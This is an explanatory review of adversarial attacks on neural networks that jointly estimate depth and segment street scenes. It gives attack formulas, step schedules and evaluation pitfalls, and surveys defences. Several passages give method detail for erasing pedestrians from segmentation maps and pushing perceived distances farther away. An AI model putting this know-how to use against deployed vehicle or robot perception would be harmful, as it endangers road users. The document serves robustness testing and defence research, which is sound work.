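# Adversarial examples against joint depth estimation and semantic segmentation: attacks, tests and defences

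## Joint depth and segmentation models, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. The best-known examples target classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, but cars and robots need more detailed information from their cameras. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Monocular depth estimation uses a single image to predict the distance to the scene at every pixel. A joint model is one neural network that does both, so an attacker can corrupt either output or both.

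### One street image through a joint model

*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) trained its street-scene models on images of 680 by 340 pixels. The network receives each image as 693,600 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each of the 231,200 pixels. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns these numbers into a coarser grid of features, in which each cell holds many numbers that summarise a patch of the image. In the model from *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017), this grid has an eighth of the image's width and height.

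A separate decoder for each task then turns the shared features into that task's output. Kendall and colleagues kept their decoders very small, with two convolutional layers each, so the tasks share most of the network. The segmentation decoder produces a probability for each class at every pixel, and the class map keeps the most probable class. The depth decoder produces one number per pixel, usually within a preset range. Both maps depend on the same pixels through the same encoder, so one altered image can damage both.

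Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss for segmentation is cross-entropy, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class at each pixel and averages it over the image. If the model gives a pixel on a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 for "pedestrian", the loss at that pixel is 0.11, and if the probability drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.3.

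Depth has two common kinds of loss. With measured distances at hand, the network can simply learn to reproduce them. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointDistill*, penalise the absolute difference between predicted and true depth. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, work with logarithms instead. Writing dᵢ for the log of the predicted depth minus the log of the true depth at pixel i, and n for the number of pixels, their loss is

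(1/n) Σ dᵢ² − (λ/n²) (Σ dᵢ)²

with λ = 0.5. The second term forgives part of any error that all pixels share. A single image leaves the overall scale of a scene ambiguous, and with λ = 0.5 a model that places everything 20% too far away pays only half of what it would pay under the first term alone.

The other kind of loss, called self-supervised, needs only video and no measured distances. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020) uses it to train a depth decoder, which predicts a depth map for the current frame. A second network estimates how the camera moved between this frame and the frames just before and after it. The depth and motion determine where each pixel of the current frame should appear in the neighbouring frames, so the program can rebuild the current frame from them. Because wrong depth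 gives a wrong reconstruction, the loss compares the reconstruction with the real frame, with 85% of the weight on a measure of local structural similarity and 15% on plain colour difference. A small extra term discourages jumps in depth where the image is smooth.

*Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018), on which Klingner and colleagues based their design, compares the current frame with its two neighbours and uses the smaller mismatch at each pixel as the loss. A patch of road that is visible now may be hidden behind a car in one of the neighbouring frames, and averaging the two comparisons would then penalise a correct depth and blur the edges of objects. An attacker who raises this loss usually makes depth worse, but the loss measures mismatch between frames and is not a direct measure of error in metres. Computing it also requires the neighbouring frames as well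 as the one under attack.

A joint model trains on a weighted sum,

L = w₁ · L(segmentation) + w₂ · L(depth).

The choice of w₁ and w₂ matters, because even expressing depth in millimetres instead of metres multiplies an absolute depth loss by a thousand. Kendall and colleagues found that performance was extremely sensitive to these weights and that each manual trial often took days, so they proposed learning the weights during training from an estimate of each task's noise. Klingner and colleagues leave each decoder's gradient unscaled and apply the weighting only where the two gradients meet in the encoder. An attacker faces a similar choice but need not use the weights from training.

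### Accuracy scores and datasets

Segmentation papers report mean intersection over union (mIoU). Each class scores TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, FP is the number of pixels the model wrongly assigns to it, and FN is the number of its pixels that the model misses, all counted over the whole test set. mIoU is the average of these scores, so every class counts equally, however few pixels it covers. With the 19 classes usually used for street scenes, an attack that erases every pedestrian lowers mIoU by at most about five points through the loss of that class, and a person reading only the mIoU could miss it.

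Depth has several scores, and a single pixel is enough to tell them apart. Let the pedestrian stand 12 metres away.

- Absolute relative error (Abs Rel) is the size of the error divided by the true depth, averaged over pixels. A prediction of 15 metres gives 0.25.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in metres. Distant pixels dominate it: a 10% error at 60 metres weighs a hundred times as much, once squared, as a 10% error at 6 metres.
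- Threshold accuracy (δ < 1.25) is the share of pixels for which the larger of predicted/true and true/predicted stays below 1.25. People describe this as "within 25% of the true depth", though the exact range for the pedestrian runs from 9.6 to 15 metres.

These definitions are worth checking before comparing numbers. The survey *Towards Real-Time Monocular Depth Estimation for Robotics* (2021) describes Abs Rel as scaled by the estimated depth, whereas the usual formula divides by the true depth. The two versions give similar values on clean images but can differ widely under attack. If the model estimates 60 metres for the pedestrian who is 12 metres away, the usual formula gives an error of 4 and the survey's version gives 0.8.

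Four datasets recur in this literature.

- Cityscapes: street scenes from about 50 cities, with 2,975 training and 500 validation images; a standard test for segmentation.
- KITTI: outdoor driving scenes with distances from a rotating laser scanner; a standard test for depth.
- NYUv2: 1,449 images from 464 indoor scenes, with depth from a Kinect sensor.
- Taskonomy: indoor scenes with labels for many tasks at once, of which Mao and colleagues used up to 11.

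KITTI's laser points are sparse and, as Eigen and colleagues note, cover only the lower part of the image. Any changes an attack makes to the depth map above that part don't affect the score.

Sources disagree on whether the joint model sacrifices accuracy for efficiency. Kendall and colleagues report that with well-chosen loss weights it beats separate networks on each task. Cheng and colleagues say that most joint methods do clearly worse than single-task models, and in their Cityscapes test a plain joint model reached an mIoU of 0.815, against 0.826 for a separate segmentation network. The separate network also had a larger encoder, so the gap cannot be attributed to sharing alone. These results are for clean images, and whether joint training makes a model harder to fool is more disputed.

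### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that a claim of robustness come with a threat model, which states the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. They argue that without one, nobody can falsify the claim.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also describes intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without gradients can estimate them by querying the model, or can build an adversarial example on a substitute model, which often transfers to the target. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defence. Security engineers have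 followed the same principle since the nineteenth century, because the design of a system rarely stays secret.

An attack can be untargeted, where any error will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular output, such as a road without the pedestrian. With a joint model, the attacker also chooses which output to attack. A single-task attack tries to corrupt only the class map or only the depth map, and a multi-task attack tries to corrupt both. Success is harder to define than it is for a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong. A class map of 231,200 pixels always contains some errors, as does a depth map, so the tester has to measure how much worse the attack made the output.

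The attacker's capability depends mostly on the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The most common version limits the change to each colour value separately, written as a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 4, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 96 to 104, and every value in the image may change at once. Other norms limit the total squared change (ℓ2) or the number of changed values (ℓ0). Some papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, where a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Klingner and colleagues define ε as the root mean square of the change. This equals the maximum change for attacks that change every value by exactly ε, but the random noise in the same paper changes some values by several times ε.

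The quantity of interest is the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on each image, averaged over images. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. An attack gives only a lower bound, because a better attack might find perturbations that cause a higher loss.

Budgets of this sort are also an idealisation, since somebody who wants to confuse a car is more likely to put an object on the road than to adjust the camera's pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails against the small changes will almost certainly fail against the realistic attacks too. Success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives this warning about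 results obtained under different threat models or objectives, such as those for a planted backdoor and a patch that degrades performance.

### The one-step attack

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). FGSM holds the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels, rather than with respect to the weights as in training.

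Let x be the image, δ the perturbation, and gⱼ the gradient of the loss with respect to the j-th colour value. For small changes the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gⱼ δⱼ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δⱼ exceeds ε in size. Each term can be settled on its own. If gⱼ is positive, the best choice is δⱼ = +ε; if it is negative, −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gⱼ|, so the whole attack is

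δ = ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε Σ|gⱼ|, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. One pass forward through the network and one back gives everything the attacker needs. On a joint model the loss can be that of either task or a weighted sum of both, and the derivation does not change.

The formula also shows why invisible changes are enough. Suppose, for illustration, that every gradient entry has size 0.000001 and ε is 4. Changing one colour value can then raise the loss by at most 0.000004. The image has 693,600 colour values, and because the attack aligns every change with the gradient, together they raise the loss by about 2.8, roughly the difference between a confident correct answer and a confident wrong one. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the loss by only about 0.003, some 830 times less, because its contributions have random signs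 and mostly cancel. (The ratio is the square root of the number of values; it shrinks if most of the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels.) Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument for a linear model. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, its output shifts by εmn, which grows with n although no single input changes by more than ε.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests its attack on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, a model for which the attack's linear step is exact. The attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but it changed pixels by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which anyone can see. The paper also reports that moving each colour value in a photograph by about one step out of 255 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

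### Many small steps

A deep network is only approximately linear, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each. The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

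1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to every colour value a random change between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, return it to the edge of the budget. In practice, also keep all values between 0 and 255.
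5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds. Optionally restart from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 compute xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where Π is the projection. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures the loss against the desired output and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce that loss.

Mądry and colleagues examined how close PGD comes to the true worst case by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and the 32-by-32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10), and they do not rule out rare, much worse points. The finding may not hold for a network with hundreds of thousands of outputs.

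Mao and colleagues used attack steps of size 1 and, following earlier work on segmentation, set the number of steps according to the budget ε, with 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. A colour value whose perturbation starts at −4 would need eight steps to reach +4, so five steps cannot cover the full range that ε = 4 allows. They also ran 10 to 100 steps at ε = 4, and those runs are more informative.

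### From classifiers to joint models

NIST dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups working independently in 2013 with the gradient-based method that made them a threat to neural networks. For some years, nearly all the work was on classifiers. Attacks on segmentation, including DAG and Houdini, appeared in 2017 and used losses designed for dense outputs. Attacks on single-image depth estimation followed from about 2019 to 2020, and by then the first robustness studies of models trained on both tasks were appearing. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that most detection methods still assumed a classifier's output and did not transfer easily to depth estimation or segmentation.

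Researchers build joint models mainly for practical reasons. Kendall and colleagues had robots in mind, where replacing several networks with one can make real-time operation possible. Cheng and colleagues give intelligent transport systems as the application and say that a joint model saves storage and training effort. They add that it can serve as the image encoder of a larger system that takes in other sensors.

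Some models are joint only during training. Klingner and colleagues in 2020 added depth as an auxiliary task, one included for its effect on the main task, and discarded the depth decoder before testing. An attacker then faces a network that outputs only the class map and needs no more computation to run than an ordinary segmentation model.

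## Fooling the segmentation output

An attacker who wants to corrupt only the class map of a joint model can run PGD on the segmentation loss and ignore the depth decoder. The gradient passes back through the segmentation decoder and the shared encoder to the pixels, as it would in a network that only segments. Researchers developed the main segmentation attacks on such networks, and the attacks apply unchanged to a joint model.

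Segmentation is harder to attack than classification because a single perturbation has to change as many of a street image's 231,200 pixel labels as possible, rather than one label for the whole image.

### Why cross-entropy wastes effort

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, trace the difficulty to the way the pixels' gradients add up. At every pixel the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Write uₐₖ for the logit of class k at pixel a. The gradient of the total loss with respect to the image x is then

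∇ₓL = Σₐ Σₖ (∂L/∂uₐₖ) · ∇ₓuₐₖ

The last factor gives the colour changes that would move a logit. The factor before it is that logit's weight in the sum. PGD keeps only the sign of the sum at each colour value, so when two pixels' contributions have opposite signs, the larger one determines the direction of the change.

With cross-entropy, the weight on the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. Suppose one pixel is already wrong, with p = 0.01, and another is still right, with p = 0.9. Their weights are 0.99 and 0.1. The wrong pixel counts about ten times as much, although the attacker has nothing left to gain from it. (With the logits of all 19 street-scene classes included, the bounds that Croce and colleagues derive put the ratio somewhere between 3 and 14.)

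The loss values show the same problem. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 at the pixel that is already misclassified raises the loss by 2.3 but doesn't change the class map. Flipping the other pixel, which with two classes means lowering p from 0.9 to just under 0.5, raises the loss by only 0.59. An attack that can't do both will therefore increase its loss more by making the first change.

In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked PSPNet, a widely used convolutional segmentation network, and found that pixels it already misclassified soon supplied most of the loss. They therefore judge an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels rather than by the loss.

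### Losses that favour the pixels still right

The earliest remedy simply drops the wrong pixels. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, picks a wrong class l′ for every pixel by shuffling the class labels. It then minimises

L = Σ (u_l − u_l′)

where u_l is the logit of the true class l and the sum runs over the pixels that are still right. Each step moves no colour value by more than half a level out of 255, and the attack stops when every pixel is wrong or after 200 steps. DAG has no fixed budget, though in the authors' example the largest change stayed below 10. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, it cut the mIoU of an early convolutional network, FCN-VGG, from 65.5 to 4.1. As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the values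 of each perturbation and added them back, and mIoU stayed at 65.5. The damage therefore came from the pattern of the perturbation and not from its size.

Houdini, which Cissé and colleagues published in the same year, aims at the score itself. mIoU has no useful gradient, because it changes only when a pixel flips. Houdini multiplies the score's loss by a smooth factor:

L = P( g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

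Here y is the true map, ŷ the predicted one, g the network's score for a whole map, ℓ a task loss such as 1 − mIoU, and γ a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The derivative of the first factor follows the bell curve, so it becomes small once the wrong map scores far higher than the true one.

Ignoring the wrong pixels has a cost, since nothing then stops them from turning right again. Gu and colleagues found that this happens within a few steps, and proposed SegPGD, which brings the wrong pixels back gradually:

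L = (1 − λ)/n · Σ(right) Lᵢ + λ/n · Σ(wrong) Lᵢ,  with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

Lᵢ is the cross-entropy at pixel i, n the number of pixels, t the current step and T the total number of steps. The first step uses only the correctly classified pixels, and by the last step λ is close to one half, which amounts to plain cross-entropy. DAG corresponds roughly to keeping λ at 0. In the paper's tests, the changing weights did better than any constant tried. But the weights don't depend on how wrong a pixel is, so if the two example pixels kept their probabilities, the wrong one would outweigh the right one again from the fifth of 20 steps.

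CosPGD, by Agnihotri and Keuper (2023), does take this into account. As Croce and colleagues write it, CosPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by

σ(u_y) / ‖σ(u)‖₂

where u_y is the true class's logit and σ squeezes every logit into the range from 0 to 1. This is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the correct answer, and it falls towards 0 as the pixel becomes confidently wrong.

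Croce and colleagues use three losses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, but unlike cross-entropy it has an upper limit. Its weight on the true class's logit has size

½ · p(1 − p) · ln((1 + p)/p)

which vanishes as p approaches 0. The second loss, masked cross-entropy, counts only the pixels that are still right. The third targets mIoU. A class's intersection over union can't exceed the share of its own pixels that the model labels correctly, so the authors divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training set. A pixel on a rare class, such as a bicycle, then counts for much more than a pixel on the road.

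The table shows the differences for the two example pixels by listing the size of each pixel's weight on its true-class logit. Only the ratio within a row matters, because PGD discards the overall scale.

| Loss | Already wrong (p = 0.01) | Still right (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| DAG | 0 | 1 |
| SegPGD, first of 20 steps | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, last of 20 steps | 0.47 | 0.05 |
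| CosPGD | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 |

(The CosPGD row assumes two classes with opposite logits and holds the similarity fixed during the step.)

A more recent attack also ranks the pixels that are still right. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, observed that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 achieves almost nothing. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correct pixels of low confidence and raises the confidence threshold at each step t:

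τ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

It also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Errors are meant to spread from weak pixels to their neighbours. But with these settings, the threshold passes 0.99 at the fourth step, and from then on EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy with class weights.

### Combining attacks

Croce and colleagues found that the best loss depends on the perturbation budget. Jensen–Shannon is stronger at small budgets, where most pixels are near the boundary between correct and incorrect classification, and masked cross-entropy is stronger at large ones. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) therefore runs all three losses and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

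SEA runs each loss for 300 steps, starting with a perturbation limit larger than the intended budget. At ε = 8, it uses a limit of 16 for 90 steps, 12 for the next 90 and 8 for the last 120, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller limit at each change. The reason for this schedule is that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, although larger budgets reduced accuracy to zero. Shrinking the limit worked better than restarts or the same number of steps at a constant ε.

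For pixel accuracy, SEA can choose the worst attack result for each image separately. But mIoU pools the pixels of the whole test set, so swapping the result for one image changes how much every other choice lowers the score. SEA therefore goes through the images in random order and accepts any swap that lowers the overall mIoU, until no swap helps. On one robust model at ε = 8, the three losses used separately reduced mIoU to 41.3, 40.6 and 38.4, and the ensemble reduced it to 34.6.

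Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further and ran ten attacks on every image, including an earlier version of SEA with four losses. The strongest attack varied from model to model. On a DeepLabv3 network trained only on attacked Cityscapes images, it was cross-entropy, run for 200 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each colour value. This left an image-averaged mIoU of 23.1, against 25.1 for the best SEA loss and 21.8 for all ten attacks together. Cross-entropy is inefficient, but an attacker who runs it for enough steps can still get good results, so a tester has no reason to leave it out.

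### The smallest perturbation that works

An attacker can also fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2023) do this with an attack called ALMA prox, which solves

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to at least 99% of pixels being wrong

The attack turns the constraint into a penalty and alternates between reducing the penalty and shrinking the perturbation. This gives a minimum budget for each image, so the tester doesn't have to choose ε in advance.

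The smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary model is tiny. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) show a Cityscapes image on which ALMA prox made a normally trained PSPNet misclassify 99.2% of pixels without changing any colour value by more than 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 0.3 of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the image with whole-number colour values would erase the perturbation. The figure is therefore a better measure of the network's sensitivity than of what an attacker could deliver in a file.

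ALMA prox, a minimum-size attack, often finds perturbations that are far larger than necessary on adversarially trained models. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 160 PASCAL VOC images, masked cross-entropy made 99% of pixels wrong on every image at a budget of 32. Even with more steps, ALMA prox failed to do this on 77% of the images. The two attacks performed about equally on a normally trained model. A minimum-size attack, like any other attack, therefore gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works.

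### Erasing one class, and one perturbation for every image

In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses the desired class map. To hide pedestrians, the map can keep the model's own prediction everywhere except on the pedestrians, where it takes the class of the nearest other surface, such as road or pavement. The attack then lowers the cross-entropy between the model's output and this map. Because most pixels should keep their class, their contribution to the loss can easily outweigh that of the few that must change. Metzen and colleagues (2017) therefore leave out pixels that already have the desired class with a confidence above a set threshold.

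An attack can produce a plausible segmentation map of a street with every pedestrian removed. Since mIoU falls only slightly when one class is lost, a tester also needs to know how many pedestrian pixels disappeared and how much of the rest of the map was preserved.

A cruder attack makes the model give every pixel the same label. Croce and colleagues show examples from ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes, where a budget of 2 was enough to make a normally trained model label a whole image "grass" or "sky". The same attack barely changed the output of their adversarially trained model.

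All these perturbations fit one image. Metzen and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are the same for every image:

minimise over δ: (1/M) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ′), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the network, the xᵢ are M training images and yᵢ′ is the desired map for each. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that their perturbations could remove pedestrians from road scenes and that they usually worked on images the attacker had not used. A universal perturbation can't adapt to the scene, so Gu and colleagues expect it to do less damage than one made for a single image. Its advantage is that the attacker computes it once, beforehand, and needs no gradient while the car is moving.

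Some attackers have to craft perturbations on a substitute network. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations transfer best between networks of the same architecture, and that summing perturbations from several networks helps. Perturbations transfer much less well to an adversarially trained target. Croce and colleagues made perturbations on a normally trained model and tested them on a robust model of the same design. At ε = 8, these lowered the robust model's mIoU only from 28.7 to 28.0, whereas a direct white-box attack lowered it to 5.4.

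### Models once called robust

DDC-AT, a training method that Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021, is the best-known defence to fail under stronger attacks. It trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and it seemed to give robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Halmosi and Jelasity tested the published PSPNet model on Cityscapes with a perturbation limit of 0.03, or 7.7 out of 255. Its mIoU was 71.7 on clean images and 28.7 under PGD with six steps. With 120 steps it fell to 14.3, which still seems to show some robustness.

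An attack on the network's internal features removed the rest. The authors' CIRA+ raises the usual cross-entropy and, with equal weight, turns the encoder's features towards a random direction:

maximise ½ · L + ½ · cos(features(x + δ), z)

where z is a random vector. This left an mIoU of 0.5, about the same as for a model with no defence at all. The authors infer that DDC-AT had only disturbed the gradients that PGD relies on.

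Two other groups reached a similar conclusion using different methods. Gu and colleagues only increased the number of steps in ordinary PGD, and the DDC-AT model's mIoU on PASCAL VOC fell from 28.5 at 10 steps to 10.5 at 100. Croce and colleagues reduced the model's mIoU to 0.1 at ε = 2, a quarter of the usual budget.

| Model and dataset | ε | Clean mIoU | Under a weaker attack | Under the strongest attack | Tested by |
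|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 7.7 | 71.7 | 28.7 (PGD, 6 steps) | 0.5 | Halmosi and Jelasity |
| PSPNet with DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 2 | 76.0 | 2.2 (SegPGD) | 0.1 | Croce and colleagues |
| PSPNet, trained on attacked images only, Cityscapes | 7.7 | 42.5 | 19.0 (PGD, 6 steps) | 10.1 | Halmosi and Jelasity |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T encoder, robust start, PASCAL VOC | 8 | 75.9 | 41.4 (SegPGD) | 34.6 | Croce and colleagues |
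| The same model | 12 | 75.9 | 15.8 (SegPGD) | 5.5 | Croce and colleagues |

The first and third rows show that under six steps of PGD, the DDC-AT model looks clearly better than the model trained only on attacked images, but under the full set of attacks it does worse. Testing with a weak attack can therefore exaggerate robustness and also make the less robust model look better.

Gu and colleagues had trained their own models on images attacked with SegPGD, again half and half, and reported an mIoU of up to 23.1 on Cityscapes after 100 steps of PGD. Because they had not released these models, Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the original code. The ten attacks reduced the mIoU of all the new models to practically zero. The new models also did worse than the originals on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, the new PSPNet scored 51.6, far below DDC-AT's 67.5 in the same evaluation, while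 Gu and colleagues had found the two methods about equal. The result is strong evidence against the training method but doesn't show what the original models would have scored.

The models by Croce and colleagues, which start from an encoder that is already robust as a classifier, resisted attacks best. Researchers disagree, however, about how to score robustness. The usual mIoU pools pixels across images, so large objects dominate it. Suppose one photograph contains a bird covering 50,000 pixels, another contains a bird covering 500, and an attack deletes the small bird from the segmentation but leaves the large one intact. The pooled score for birds is 99%, while the average of the per-image scores is 50%.

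Halmosi and colleagues scored the smaller of two such models on PASCAL VOC with both pooled and image-averaged mIoU. Their attacks lowered the pooled score from 72.1 to 32.8 and the image-averaged score from 74.1 to 13.2. In their example pictures, the small birds disappear and a large one partly remains. They suggest that the model learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. The difference matters a lot for a car, because a pedestrian far ahead is a small object. Background pixels also inflate the score, because they make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set. On a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples, pixel accuracy under attack was 46% with the background and 9% without it.

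### Transformers and promptable models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Croce and colleagues also tested Segmenter, which has a transformer encoder, on ADE20K. After adversarial training, its mIoU was 28.7 on clean images, 14.9 at ε = 4 and 5.4 at ε = 8. The corresponding scores for a convolutional model with more than twice as many parameters were 31.7, 17.2 and 4.9. At ε = 8, the perturbation limit most papers use, the transformer kept more of its pixel accuracy (33% against 26%), but both models had similarly low mIoU.

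More recent work hasn't always used the stronger tests. Song and colleagues evaluated EroSeg on two convolutional models, PSPNet and DeepLabv3. On PASCAL VOC at ε = 8, it cut mIoU to below 3 within 10 steps and did more damage than PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD at every number of steps they tried, but they didn't compare it with SEA. They then trained models on EroSeg examples and reported that the best DeepLabv3 had an mIoU of 26.6 on PASCAL VOC under 20 steps of PGD. DDC-AT, which also trains on clean and attacked images together, once had similar numbers under short PGD attacks, so the new models' robustness remains unproven until they are tested against stronger attacks.

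With promptable models such as Segment Anything (SAM), the user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there without naming its class. Losses that push a pixel away from its true class therefore don't apply directly, and the attacker has to change whether the model places a pixel inside the outline. A perturbation that works for one click may also fail for the next. DarkSAM (2024) is designed to make SAM segment nothing, and a 2025 follow-up applies universal perturbations to SAM 2, the successor to SAM, to try to fool it whatever the prompt. Because the output has no classes, success rates against these models can't be compared with the mIoU figures for street scenes.

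## Fooling the depth output

An attacker can corrupt only the depth map in the same way, by running PGD on the depth loss. Because depth is a continuous value rather than a label, the attacker has to decide how large an error to aim for and whether to make each pixel's predicted distance closer or farther.

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, computed a perturbation that made a depth network predict the mirror image of a street. When they added it to the photograph at a quarter, half and three quarters of its full strength, the predicted scene changed smoothly from the original to the mirrored one. They also made one perturbation that brought the predicted scene 10% closer and another that pushed it 10% farther away, and the two nearly cancelled when added together.

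### Direction, region or target map

An untargeted attack maximises L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the depth network and y the true depth map. If L is the squared error, a pixel's weight in the gradient is proportional to its current error, so a pixel that is 20 metres off counts ten times as much as one that is 2 metres off. In segmentation, cross-entropy similarly puts weight on pixels whose labels are already wrong, which wastes the attacker's effort. A wrong distance can always get worse, however, and this raises the RMSE, so the effort is wasted only if the attacker wants as many pixels as possible to fail the 25% threshold. It then makes sense to drop the pixels that already fail, as masked cross-entropy does.

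An attacker who doesn't know the true distances can use the model's own clean prediction as y. The error and the gradient of the squared error are then both zero at the start, so FGSM has no direction to follow. PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random point.

The direction of a depth error matters in driving, because a car may not brake for a pedestrian who seems too far away, but brakes early for one who seems too close. RMSE treats both errors alike, but for nearby objects, errors that overestimate distance can be much larger. If the model's range ends at 80 metres, it can place a pedestrian who is 12 metres away at most 12 metres too close, but up to 68 metres too far. An untargeted attack on RMSE therefore tends to make nearby objects seem farther away. An attacker who wants a particular direction can raise or lower the average predicted depth.

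To move one object, the attacker builds a target map

T = C · M + y · (1 − M)

where the mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and C is the desired distance. The attack then minimises the difference between f(x + δ) and T. T can also be any other depth map, such as that of a different street.

Targeted attacks on segmentation don't carry over directly. DAG pushes each pixel away from its original class and towards a chosen one, and because class probabilities sum to one, the first push helps the second. Wong and colleagues tried the same combination on depth and found that it overshot, since moving away from the original distance has no natural end. They kept only the pull towards the target and divided the error by the target depth:

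L = |f(x + δ) − T| / T

### Inverse depth favours distant pixels

Many depth networks predict inverse depth, q = 1/z, instead of the distance z. With a pair of cameras, inverse depth is proportional to disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the two images. The same small change in q changes the distance of a far point much more than that of a near one. Lowering q by 0.01 moves a point at 5 metres (q = 0.20) to 5.26 metres and a point at 50 metres (q = 0.02) to 100 metres.

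| Effect of lowering inverse depth by 0.01 | Point at 5 m | Point at 50 m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.26 m | 50 m | 190 |
| Squared error | 0.07 m² | 2,500 m² | 36,100 |
| Relative error | 0.05 | 1.00 | 19 |
| Error in log depth | 0.05 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Error in inverse depth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For small changes, dz = −z² · dq, so the same shift in the network's output q moves a point ten times as far away by a hundred times as many metres. An attack that maximises RMSE on such a network will therefore use most of its perturbation budget on distant points. Lowering q increases the error more than raising it, because lowering q by 0.01 moves a point from 50 to 100 metres, while raising it by 0.01 moves the point only to 33 metres. The resulting RMSE may be alarmingly high even if the predicted distance to the car 5 metres ahead has hardly changed.

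An attacker who cares about nearby objects should measure the loss in inverse depth, q, or restrict it to those objects. The extreme case is q = 0, or infinite distance. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the target for a printed patch against two-camera systems.

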